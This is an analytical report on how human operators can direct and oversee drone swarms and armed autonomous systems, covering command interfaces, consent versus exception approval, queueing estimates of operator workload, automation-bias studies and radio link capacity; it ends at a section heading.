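When the Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced, it said the evaluation had looked at, among other things, whether operators could easily direct, manage and understand different vehicles, but it gave no figures. Newsroom America reports that the department will publish the results once the competition is over. An official said the companies are building software that cuts operators' workload, but without figures this only describes the goal, so it is still unknown how many vehicles one person can direct with the software. The department's earlier drone programme, Replicator, is a reason to be cautious about announcements of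 progress. It was meant to deliver thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, but Defense One notes that it missed an important deadline.

The demonstration on 8 January showed only one coordinated attack by four drones in a prepared exercise, so it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence. Outsiders could judge how the orchestrator affects human control only if the Pentagon published how often operators misunderstood what their vehicles were doing, and how long they took to notice and correct a wrong order.

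### Counting vehicles per person in civil fleets

Civil companies have an incentive to put many vehicles under one person. Adams told Oregon State University that large-scale drone delivery makes business sense but will require one person to be responsible for very many drones. In simulator tests, Wing's pilots generally coped with an average of 76. Unlike the OFFSET vehicles, these drones did not have to look for enemies.

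Remote assistants for robotaxis (self-driving taxis) respond to requests for help rather than watching every car. A car sends a request when it can't determine what to do, for example at a blocked street. The assistant answers a question or suggests a route while the car continues to handle the driving. How many cars one assistant can support depends mainly on how often the cars send requests and how long each answer takes.

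Ratios of vehicles to people can be misleading because there are several ways to count. Suppose a company has 300 cars, 100 of them on the road, and 10 assistants on duty. It can truthfully report either 30 cars per assistant or 10. If two assistants are on a break, the second figure is 12.5. None of these figures shows how many cars an assistant handles at once, which is usually one. A regulator who wants to know whether the assistants have enough time should ask for the number of requests per hour, how long each takes and the longest wait.

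Average workload can also hide dangerous peaks. Suppose that one assistant supports 40 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a minute. The assistant is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, or 67 percent of the time, just below the 70 percent at which people's performance tends to decline. If a power cut then switches off the traffic lights and each car asks for help every 10 minutes, the same 40 cars produce 240 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep four people busy without a break.

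A robotaxi waiting for an operator's answer can often stop, although it may block the street. A long queue of requests is therefore more often inconvenient than deadly, and a company can accept a ratio of vehicles to operators that would be reckless for armed drones. A drone uses up its battery while it waits, and a lorry it is watching may keep driving.

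## Speech, gesture, touch and virtual reality as means of command

How long a drone or a car waits for help depends partly on how the operator gives the command. Finding a drone in a list, opening its menu and typing a new height takes longer than touching the drone on a map and saying "climb to 80 metres". Engineers have therefore tried speech, touch, gestures and body movement for giving orders, and sound, vibration and headsets for keeping the operator informed. They call a control station that combines several of these channels a multimodal interface.

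### Why combine several channels

The usual argument for combining channels comes from the American psychologist Christopher Wickens. According to his multiple-resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate attentional resources. So do handling words and handling spatial images, and speaking and moving one's hands. Two tasks interfere with each other less if they draw on different resources, so people can listen to a warning while watching a video more easily than they can watch two videos.

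An operator directing drones over villages could say "drone seven, hold" while still watching a lorry, whereas with a mouse they would first have to find drone seven on the map. Speech helps less when the operator has to read one message while listening to another, because they have two sets of words to process and will probably lose track of one.

Operators can combine channels to use the strengths of each, such as speech for naming an action and touch for showing a place. Saying "search here" while touching the map is quicker than describing a bend in an unnamed track.

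They can also back each other up, as when an operator says "stop" and makes a stop sign at the same time. Suppose that in a noisy room the software misses 5 percent of real orders on each channel, and wrongly detects an order 1 percent of the time when nobody has given one. If the two channels fail independently, the result depends on how the designer combines them:

| Rule | Real orders missed | False orders accepted |
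|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either channel is enough | 0.25% | About 2% |
| Both channels must agree | About 10% | 0.01% |

It makes sense to accept "stop" by either voice or gesture, because a needless halt usually does less harm than a missed one, but to require both for an attack. Neither rule helps if the operator has picked the wrong drone, because the spoken command and the gesture will then both refer to that drone.

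### How software joins words and gestures

Barber, Howard and Walter, in *A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming*, describe one such system in detail. They built it about ten years ago for a soldier commanding a single ground robot, but software for a fleet has to go through much the same steps:

1. A microphone records the soldier's voice and a glove records hand movements. Making a fist marks the start of a gesture, and opening the hand marks its end.
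2. One program turns the speech into text. Another matches the movement to a known signal, such as "pause". Each attaches a confidence score to its result.
3. The software discards any result with too low a score.
4. If the soldier finishes a gesture while still speaking, the software waits for the end of the phrase and then pairs the two. If they mean the same thing, it keeps only the words.
5. It compares the order with what the robot is doing. If the robot has already paused, for example, it ignores "pause".
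6. It translates the order into a formal instruction and sends it to the robot.

Barber and colleagues timed the components separately and found that together they took a median of 0.57 seconds after the soldier had finished, nearly all of it spent working out what a sentence referred to. That is fast enough for most purposes. But because the software waits for both speech and gesture, a soldier who notices a mistake halfway through a long spoken order and signs "pause" would have to stop talking before the software acted on the sign. The software should therefore act on a stop command without waiting for the other channel.

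The glove could recognise a pointing finger, but Barber and colleagues had not yet made pointing part of any command. Their system could accept the same command by voice and hand, but an operator could not say "go there" and point to the place.

To pair an operator's words with a place, the software also has to know how much time may pass between speaking and pointing. Haas, Fields and colleagues (2010), in *Extreme Scalability*, measured this for the US Army with 12 Marines. Each Marine saw a swarm on a touchscreen map and was told, for example, to put a waypoint at a certain crossroads. The Marine had to say "waypoint" and touch the spot, in either order.

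The Marines spoke first in 77 percent of cases, and on average touched the screen 1.3 seconds after starting to speak. When they touched first, they spoke 0.8 seconds later. Those who spoke first often finished the phrase before reaching for the screen. Habits differed a great deal. Seven Marines spoke first at least 95 percent of the time, and two nearly always touched first.

Software could be designed to pair a spoken word with a touch only if they come within two seconds of each other. If the gaps Haas and colleagues measured followed a bell curve, this limit would miss about 18 percent of the orders that began with speech, but hardly any that began with a touch. A three-second limit would miss less than 2 percent of the orders that began with speech. But it would also give the operator more time to touch the map for another reason, such as scrolling, and the software might then send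 the drones to wherever the finger landed.

The Marines called the controls fast and simple. They didn't try any other kind of control station, so the experiment doesn't show that speech and touch work better than a mouse.

### Noise, pointing errors and accidental orders

Soldiers already use hand signals when explosions and gunfire drown out voices and radios (Hartnett, Elliott and colleagues, 2018, *Wearable Concepts for Gesture-Based Robot Control, Direction Localization, and Communication*). Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2018, but a designer still has to choose how confident the software must be before it acts on an order. A high threshold forces operators in noisy places to repeat themselves, but lowering it lets more misheard orders through.

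Ordinary conversation can also set off a command. Barber and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting only a fixed set of phrases, each starting with the robot's call sign, "husky". An operator with 20 drones would need 20 call signs that don't sound alike, and would have to remember which one belongs to each drone.

Pointing is less exact than it feels. On a map drawn at one centimetre to 100 metres, a fingertip a centimetre wide may cover several houses. Someone pointing at a real building 400 metres away will miss it by 35 metres if they are five degrees off. Precision also takes time. The Marines took an average of 4.9 seconds to touch a crossroads but 3.9 to touch any point along a road. A lorry moving at 10 metres a second travels 13 metres in the 1.3 seconds between the spoken word and the touch, so the software needs a rule for whether "there" means where the lorry was or where it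 is now.

One of the teams in DARPA's OFFSET exercises ran into several of these problems outdoors. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's system, in which one operator drew symbols on a map, each standing for an order such as scanning a building. Software recognised the symbol, took its centre as the location and replaced it with an icon. The operator could move the icon, delete it by scribbling over it, or circle the robots that should do the job, before selecting "Execute Now".

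A second operator walked through the mock town in an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the real view. Markers showed where the robots were, even behind buildings. The operator could draw the same symbols in the air, or pinch at a building, wait for it to glow green and say the order. The robots went to the building that the symbol lined up with in the software's model of the town, but if it lined up with nothing, the software used the operator's own position. One user complained, "I drew at the wrong location. Now there's a tactic at my feet."

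The headset tracked users' hands constantly, so people who gestured while talking could give orders by accident. The team adjusted the software's thresholds and advised users to keep their hands away from their faces unless they meant to give an order.

The team had trained the software on the regular operators' drawings, and it almost always recognised them. It often failed with visitors, who commonly asked for buttons instead. Williamson and colleagues reply that real operators would train the software beforehand, and that buttons for so many orders would clutter the screen. That's reasonable in normal operation, but a soldier who suddenly has to take over from an injured colleague may find that the station recognises only the colleague's drawings.

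One advantage of the headset for control was that its wearer could compare the map with reality. When the operator at the map drew a boundary along a ditch, the person in the headset could see whether the line matched the real ditch. The team also reports that operators managed tests with up to about 100 robots. However, its evidence for both interfaces consists of observations and users' comments, with no count of misread orders or comparison with an ordinary control station.

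### What it costs to confirm an order

In the OFFSET system, the map operator could check each order before it took effect, but an order drawn in the air went straight to the robots with default settings. A confirmation step would have let the user catch the tactic placed at their own feet.

None of these experiments measured how long confirmation takes. As a rough estimate, it would take four seconds if the software needs three to read an order back and the operator needs one to say "confirm". A lorry over the villages travels 40 metres in that time. The operator who made 140 inputs in 11 minutes at the simulated chemical plant would have spent more than nine of those minutes on confirmation if every input had needed it.

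Whether confirming orders is worth the time depends on how often the software is wrong. Barber and colleagues chose a speech recogniser that had classified 98.96 percent of a set of commands correctly in earlier tests, an error rate of about one in 96. At four seconds each, confirming 96 orders takes 384 seconds. If confirmation catches every error, it saves time only when the average mistake takes more than six minutes to fix. If noise raises the error rate to one in 10, the break-even point falls to 40 seconds.

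Photographing the wrong barn wastes a minute, but a strike on the wrong lorry can't be undone. It therefore makes more sense to match the confirmation required to the harm an order could do than to use one rule for every order. The operator could redirect a camera immediately, while the software would read back any order that sends drones into a new area or involves a weapon.

### Steering a swarm with the body

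In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View*, Chen, Giannoli and Floreano (2026) had people control a drone swarm with their upper bodies. Fourteen participants flew 15 simulated drones through obstacle courses, wearing a headset that showed the view from a drone near the back of the swarm. They leaned to move the swarm forwards, backwards or sideways, and raised or lowered both hands to change its height. Moving their hands apart spread the drones out, and turning their heads rotated the view. Each participant also flew the swarm with an ordinary hand-held transmitter with two sticks and a knob.

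With body control, participants finished 19.4 percent faster than with the transmitter, saving an average of 22 seconds, and the swarm took a 7 percent shorter path. This was probably because body control made it easier to combine commands, for instance by squeezing the swarm together while flying forwards and climbing. Participants changed three or more commands at once for 16 percent of their steering time with body control, compared with 5 percent with the transmitter.

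All 14 participants found body control more physically demanding than the transmitter, by an average of 41 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy, crashes, drones cut off from the group or total workload, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using one's body, because the researchers calibrated the body interface to each person and smoothed its commands, but did neither for the transmitter.

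Turning the head more than 10 degrees rotates the swarm's view, so the operator can't look around freely without giving an order. Several participants accidentally changed the swarm's height by lowering their hands as they leaned forward, though they soon adapted. Sitting upright again stops the swarm, which seems a natural way to halt it, but Chen and colleagues didn't test how fast people could do this in an emergency.

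A designer also has to decide how strongly a movement should override the swarm's own behaviour. Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, express this as a formula for each drone:

new direction = direction from the swarm's rules + α × operator's influence

Suppose the rules send a drone north and the operator pushes east with equal strength. If α, the weight given to the operator's push, is 0, the drone keeps flying north. At 0.5 it turns 27 degrees towards the east, and at 5 it turns 79 degrees. In virtual reality, a supervisor with a controller in each hand used this method to guide 16 simulated drones through a narrow canyon that the swarm could not cross by itself.

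A high α gives the operator more say over where the drones go, but it weakens the effect of the competing rules that keep them together and prevent collisions. The operator may therefore lose some control over the distance between drones. Barclay and Jerath show that the method can work, but they don't test how well different people use it.

### A model city in a headset

A headset can also show the whole fleet from outside. Xu and colleagues built a miniature city that inspection pilots could turn and enlarge to see each drone's route and the walls still to inspect. A flat map and a list of the drones' states appeared beside it, and sounds signalled warnings and landings.

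Pilots could pick a drone from the model, steer it using its camera and return to the overview while the other drones kept going or held their positions. In an early version, the model automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom and a marker above the drone.

As the fleet grew, pilots became more aware of the overall picture but less aware of the details. When Xu and colleagues asked pilots which buildings had drones working on them, the average awareness score rose from 0.65 with 5 drones to 0.80 with 15. When pilots were asked how many buildings had a finished wall, the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The researchers didn't test another type of display, so the pilots might have done better or worse with flat screens.

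A detailed model can also look more reliable than it is. When a simulated drone lost satellite positioning, its miniature in the model appeared in the wrong place, and pilots needed the camera to fly it precisely. Yet one pilot said the model gave them more confidence to fly without watching the live video. That confidence is justified only while the reported positions are correct.

### Information that the operator can feel

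A control station can also inform the operator through the skin and muscles. *Haptic Shape-Based Management of Robot Teams in Cordon and Patrol*, by McDonald, Colton and colleagues, describes a 2017 experiment at Brigham Young University that used a handle that pushed back against the operator's hand rather than vibrating. Each of the 19 participants directed 10 simulated robots that formed a ring around a building. Participants could push the ring into a new shape and feel it resist like modelling clay. The robots appeared on one screen and their sensor readings on another, so participants often had to look away from the robots.

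The resistance helped participants find significantly more hidden targets in the harder sessions, though not in the easier ones. It didn't significantly change their workload or their awareness of the situation, which was measured by asking them questions about it. In a small follow-up, seven people worked without seeing the robots' positions, and their average scores dropped by no more than 6 percent. This fits Wickens's theory, since people could feel the shape of the group while their eyes were busy elsewhere.

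Hartnett and colleagues tested vibration with 20 soldiers who had to turn towards a threat and state its distance. A belt could show the direction by vibrating on the side facing the threat, and the distance by the number of pulses. Soldiers took an average of 5.2 seconds to respond to spoken cues alone, 3.6 seconds to vibration alone, and 3.0 seconds when vibration gave the direction and speech gave the distance. They made no distance errors with this combination. Two soldiers had particular trouble with spoken compass directions and sometimes faced the opposite way.

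A vibrating belt suits a soldier outdoors because the soldier's left and right match the surroundings. The direction of a vibration means less to an operator watching 20 drones on a map, and several drones may need help at once.

The same soldiers compared a glove with a game controller for commanding one ground robot. Hartnett and colleagues found that marking a target with the robot's arm took an average of 41 seconds with the glove and 55 with the controller, but the average miss was 6 centimetres with the glove and 3 with the controller. Driving took 97 seconds with the glove and 77 with the controller.

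### Voice command in the Pentagon's contest

The Pentagon wants its orchestrator to accept spoken orders in plain English. DroneDJ (2026) describes five phases of the contest, which start with software alone and end with live demonstrations. The later tasks include "target-related awareness and sharing".

Nothing published so far shows how often the competing companies' software misinterprets a spoken order, whether it reads orders back, or how well it works amid gunfire or when the soldier is out of breath.

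Accepting orders in plain English also removes a safeguard. Barber and colleagues' recogniser had a fixed list of phrases, and anything not on the list was unlikely to become an order. A modern language model can handle far more phrases, but it can also assign a plausible meaning to almost any sentence, including a misheard one. If an operator says "search the north bank" and the software transcribes "north" as "south", the drones will set off without any error message. The operator then has to notice from the map that the drones are on the wrong side of the river.

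### Do these interfaces improve control or only speed?

An interface can be quick and comfortable without helping the operator understand what the machines are doing, notice a mistake or stop it in time. Most experiments have measured speed, performance and comfort, which are easier to test.

| Study | Speed, performance and comfort | Understanding | Noticing a wrong action | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
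| Haas and colleagues | Response times, opinions | No | No | No |
| Barber and colleagues | Processing time | No | No | No |
| McDonald and colleagues | Targets found, workload | Questions during the task | No | No |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Response times, accuracy, workload | Only of the signals themselves | No | No |
| Williamson and colleagues | Users' comments | Users' comments | No | No |
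| Barclay and Jerath | Passage through a canyon | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Walls inspected, workload | Questions during pauses | Partly, by asking which drones had stopped and why | No |
| Chen and colleagues (body motion) | Completion time, crashes, workload | No | No | No |

Only two of the eight studies used questions to test how well people understood the wider situation. McDonald and colleagues found no significant improvement, and Xu and colleagues did not compare their interface with another. None of the studies measured how long an operator takes to stop a wrong action.

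A 2017 meta-analysis in *Applied Ergonomics* suggests that the choice of channel may not matter most. Hocraffer and Nam examined 27 papers on interfaces for managing drone swarms. According to Ernst et al.'s summary, operators' workload and situation awareness seemed to benefit from interfaces adapted to the user and the mission, and from more automation in the swarm. An army could make both changes without replacing the mouse.

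Speed matters for control when an operator already knows something is wrong. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 20 metres during a two-second search for the stop button, so a spoken "stop" could prevent harm. But quicker orders would increase fan-out only slightly. If speech cut the attention each drone over the villages needs from 30 seconds to 25, the cautious estimate would rise from 4 drones to 4.3.

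Researchers could test whether an interface improves control by planting errors. The software would misinterpret one order in 20, sending drones to the wrong village or to 15 metres instead of 50, and the researchers would record how many of these errors operators notice. Repeating the test with speech, a touchscreen and a mouse would show how far the drones get with each before somebody stops them.

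## Approving or stopping many actions in little time

A quick way to say "stop" helps only once the operator has decided to say it. An army can design armed drones for management by consent, in which a drone acts only after a person approves, or management by exception, in which it acts unless a person objects in time. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, places the two side by side on a ten-step scale of automation from 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts regardless of the human. The difference matters most when the operator is too busy to answer, because the drone then fires under management by exception but not under management by consent.

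### Consent makes a queue

Suppose the 20 drones over the villages need consent for every strike, and the operator does nothing except judge their reports. Two reports arrive in an average minute and each takes an average of 25 seconds, so the operator is busy 83 percent of the time. If a report arrived exactly every 30 seconds and took exactly 25, none would ever have to wait. But reports bunch together by chance, and some lorries are harder to judge than others. The simplest model of a queue treats both the arrivals and the judging times as random, and gives this formula:

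average wait = average judging time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

For the villages, the average wait is 25 × 0.833 ÷ 0.167 = 125 seconds, during which a lorry travels 1.25 kilometres. About one report in nine waits more than five minutes.

With 10 drones, a report waits an average of 18 seconds for the operator to judge it. With 20 drones, the wait is seven times as long, because the operator has little spare time to clear a backlog. With 24 drones, reports arrive as fast as the operator can judge them, and the queue grows without limit.

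An operator can shorten a growing queue by spending less time on each report, and the first few seconds saved make the biggest difference. With 20 drones, cutting the time per report from 25 seconds to 20 reduces the average wait from 125 seconds to 40. At 10 seconds per report, the wait falls to 5 seconds and the operator is busy only a third of the time. A commander who monitored the queue would see faster decisions and a less busy operator, but not whether the operator had made out what was under the tarpaulin. Suppose that 110 of the 120 vehicles reported in an hour are harmless, and that the operator wrongly approves one in 100 of these after 25 seconds' thought but one in 10 after 10 seconds. Wrongly approved strikes would then rise from about one an hour to 11. These error rates are guesses, but the waiting times would be the same whatever the true rates were.

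### Exception turns silence into permission

Management by exception gets rid of the queue by letting each request expire. Suppose the drones strike every vehicle they report unless the operator objects, and that the operator has 30 seconds to open a report, after which the drone holds fire until the operator has judged it. The same assumptions about randomness give these results:

| Drones | Consent: operator busy | Consent: average wait | Exception: operator busy | Exception: reports not opened in time |
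|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 18 seconds | 36% | 13% |
| 20 | 83% | 125 seconds | 61% | 26% |
| 24 | 100% | No limit | 69% | 31% |
| 40 | 100% | No limit | 87% | 48% |

Under management by exception, drones strike unless the operator objects. An operator managing 20 drones this way is busy 61 percent of the time, below the 70 percent at which performance tends to decline, yet the drones carry out about 30 strikes an hour that nobody has considered. The operator could object to every report they had no time to open, but that would amount to management by consent, where each strike needs approval, and would require more inputs from the operator.

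*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews early experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlled up to four simulated drones. Consent produced the best performance, awareness and trust. But Cummings and Mitchell note that a follow-up study found no difference between the two methods, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that consent could overwhelm an operator with requests.

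Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment included a test of whether people could stop an attack. Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list mid-mission and announced this in a chat message, and participants then had to keep their drones from destroying it. Those working by exception were the most aware of the current situation, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that they performed best on several measures. But they destroyed more of the removed targets than people who fired the weapons themselves with the help of a graphical timeline.

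This is weak evidence against management by exception. Participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in the experiment, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant, and people who fired by hand with only a text table also made more of these mistakes. Workload had a clearer effect, since seven of the eight mistakes happened in the busier sessions. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance.

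Their conclusion is sensible even without the experiment, because it follows from the consequences of a late answer. Over the villages, a late answer usually means a missed target under consent, where the machine waits for approval, but it can mean dead farmers under exception, where the machine acts unless stopped. On a ship facing an incoming missile, doing nothing may be deadlier than firing, which is the best argument for exception in air defence.

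### Why people approve wrong suggestions

Requiring an operator's consent can fail to prevent mistakes even when the operator has enough time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and others in which people accepted or rejected plans for four, six or eight armed drones. The operators began "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and they killed more non-targets when there was more automation. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The same bias can make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

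Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore defer to it more than people who know nothing. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so some participants who switched were using the AI well to correct a mistake rather than showing bias.

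In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On pictures that participants could check against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years later, in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

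Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the more common problem. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it includes people who had already given the same answer as the AI and had no reason to switch.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. In one experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, little better than guessing.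 They had no time limit for answering, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice better because they could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only an uncertain memory. The tasks and people also differed in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation. If it is right, an operator needs evidence independent of the machine's suggestion, such as a view of the lorry from another angle. An operator who has only a blurred picture and the word "military" is more like someone trying to remember a symbol.

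Time pressure probably makes people defer more to AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment in pathology, average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 people in virtual reality. They had two and a half seconds to say whether an object on the ground, seen from a simulated drone, was a target, while a coloured marker showed the AI's answer. When the AI was right, they were right about 87 to 90 percent of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2 percent if its answer appeared instantly and 61.1 percent if it appeared after a delay. A delay may give people time to form their own view, but the faster AI was also less accurate, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was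 due to timing.

Soldiers don't defer to machines on everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, no participant who received moral advice from a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several distrusted a computer's moral judgment. However, the study recorded how people explained their choices in moral dilemmas, and someone who would reject a robot's moral advice might still accept its identification of a lorry as military.

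Better software can make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Wrong strikes may still fall. If software makes 10 mistakes in 100 suggestions and the operator catches half, five remain. If better software makes one mistake and the operator misses it, only one remains. Civilians are safer in the second case, but the operator no longer works as a fail-safe, and nobody would notice if the enemy learned to fool the software or bad weather made it less accurate.

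### Air-defence crews with authority but little understanding

Air-defence crews have worked with similar automation for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air-defence systems and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that automation had turned crews from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

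The American Patriot system shows how management by exception can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The crews were allowed to stop a launch but had little basis for deciding whether to. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, they had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training for such a complex system. Horowitz and Kahn add that the army's normal practice favoured the automatic settings.

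Trusting the machine less would not have prevented every accident. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes, who had the authority to decide, misidentified an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and shot it down. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Bode and Watts also examine the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They argue that operators need to understand how a system chooses targets, where it tends to go wrong, and what is happening around them, and that they need to be able to question the system's choices. They consider rigorous training necessary but insufficient, which is a reason not to expect too much from the West Point results.

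Bode and Watts chose these cases because they had gone wrong, so they don't show how often crews fail. At least 89 countries' armed forces use air-defence systems, usually without mistakenly shooting down an airliner. The accidents do show that a crew's right to refuse an attack is a poor safeguard when the crew can't tell whether to refuse. The problem may well be worse over the villages, where military and civilian lorries share the same roads.

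### What could help, and what it would cost

Armies could ease the load on the operator of the 20 drones in several ways. The table applies the queue formula, or a standard extension of it, to each change separately. All the figures assume management by consent.

| Change | Average wait | Does a person judge each target? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 seconds | Yes |
| Judging time cut to 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Only briefly |
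| Most urgent quarter of reports first | 26 seconds for these, 158 for the rest | Yes, in an order set beforehand |
| Convoys of five judged as one target | 5 seconds | No |
| Limit that holds back half the reports | 18 seconds | Only those let through |
| One test item in every 20 | 179 seconds | Yes |
| Second person who checks approvals | 125 seconds, then 2 | Yes, twice if approved |
| Second operator who shares the queue | 5 seconds | Yes |

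Ranking reports by risk leaves the operator with the same amount of work, but it helps if the ranking relies on something easy to measure, such as how soon a vehicle will reach houses. If the software ranks vehicles by how dangerous they look, a mistake can leave an urgent report waiting for more than two and a half minutes. The operator still judges each case, but whether a case gets a timely answer depends on the ranking rule.

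Approving similar targets in batches saves a lot of time. An operator who spends 25 seconds on a convoy of five lorries spends five seconds on each, less than even the hurried operator spends. If one suggested target in 20 is wrong, a batch of 10 has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot might overlook one civilian aircraft in a rapidly produced list. Batches are easier to justify when the same evidence covers every target, as with a salvo of incoming missiles. When lorries merely look alike, the operator is approving a category chosen beforehand. An operator who approves targets before a drone loses contact may not even know which vehicles the approval will cover.

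The rule chosen beforehand sometimes matters more than the time spent on each case. Early press reports said that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to consider each target proposed by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and instead emphasize the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the most important decision was the choice of that level, which was made before reviewers saw any target.

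Limiting the number of requests gives the operator more time for each one. The limit has to apply to short periods, because 60 requests an hour could still include 10 in one minute. The drones must also leave a vehicle alone if they can't ask about it, or the limit would let them attack without approval. The army would miss some real targets as a result, and a rule would determine which ones. But an overloaded operator may ignore part of the fleet anyway, and a limit would at least let a commander choose in advance what to neglect. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two participants are only weak evidence.

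Test items are false reports with known answers, which supervisors mix with real ones to check whether the operator is paying attention. The operator still judges every real case, but the extra work adds to delays when there is already a queue. Making one item in 20 a test raises the average wait by 43 percent. The operator would see about six tests an hour, and someone who wrongly approves one test in five would still have a 26 percent chance of passing all six. Supervisors would therefore quickly detect an operator who approves everything, but could need several shifts to detect one who is merely careless. Operators might also learn to recognise the false reports.

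A second reviewer adds a judgement to the operator's instead of replacing it. A reviewer who checked every report would have as long a queue as the operator. If the operator approves only one report in 10, a reviewer who checks just the approvals has a light workload. The review adds about 27 seconds to the decision, and a lorry travels 270 metres in that time, so the reviewer also has to check where the lorry is now.

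The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each independently misses one wrong target in 10, together they miss one in 100. If both trust the same wrong suggestion, the second person adds almost nothing. Baker and colleagues combined their participants' answers into simulated teams of eight. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the teams were right 74 percent of the time with the fast AI and 100 percent with the slow AI. These people never worked together, but the result is a reason to hide the AI's suggestion and the operator's decision from the second reviewer until that person has reached a view.

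A second operator who shares the queue cuts the wait to five seconds while still giving each report its full 25 seconds. No other change in the table does both. The two operators would have to agree who handles what, as the commanders in the mock-town trial found, and each would sometimes receive a report from a drone they hadn't been following. The army would also lose much of the staff savings it wanted from the drones.

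The US military has been moving towards using fewer people for targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study of Maven, software that helps to identify targets, in which 20 people in an American corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The comparison shows how much labour the software saves, but not how long anyone spent considering each target. In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used Maven to speed up attacks on thousands of targets.

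## Radio links and jamming

The radio link determines how much an operator can see and whether an order arrives in time to have an effect. A second operator can share the queue only if the link delivers usable pictures to both people and carries their decisions back to the drones.

### What a link has to carry

*Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a survey of civil drones, lists three kinds of traffic on control links: commands from the ground, status reports from the drones, and messages between drones to prevent collisions. Even a drone that flies its whole mission by itself needs a control link so that a person can step in during an emergency. Camera images are a separate kind of traffic and need much more bandwidth.

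Commands need little capacity because the drone's own software does the flying. An order to search a certain spot can consist of the drone's number, a latitude, a longitude, a height and a speed. At 32 bits each, the order is 160 bits long. Video needs far more. A full-HD picture has about two million pixels, so at 24 bits per pixel it takes about 50 million bits, and thirty pictures a second take 1.5 billion. Compression can reduce this to about 4 million bits a second (4 Mbit/s), partly by sending only what has changed since the last picture and partly by discarding fine detail, which the operator may need over the villages.

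Published estimates differ, but video needs far more capacity than commands. *Potential Data Link Candidates for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) suggests that 3 kbit/s may be enough to send a drone's basic data to its pilot, but that adding video raises this to 1 Mbit/s. *Accessing From The Sky* (2019) allows 60 to 100 kbit/s for command and control, several Mbit/s for full-HD video and more than 30 Mbit/s for 4K video. A table in *UAV Control and Communication Enabled Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), based on work by the body that sets mobile-phone standards, lists at least 25 Mbit/s for a rescue drone to send data and only 300 kbit/s for it to receive data.

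### Five live views from 20 drones

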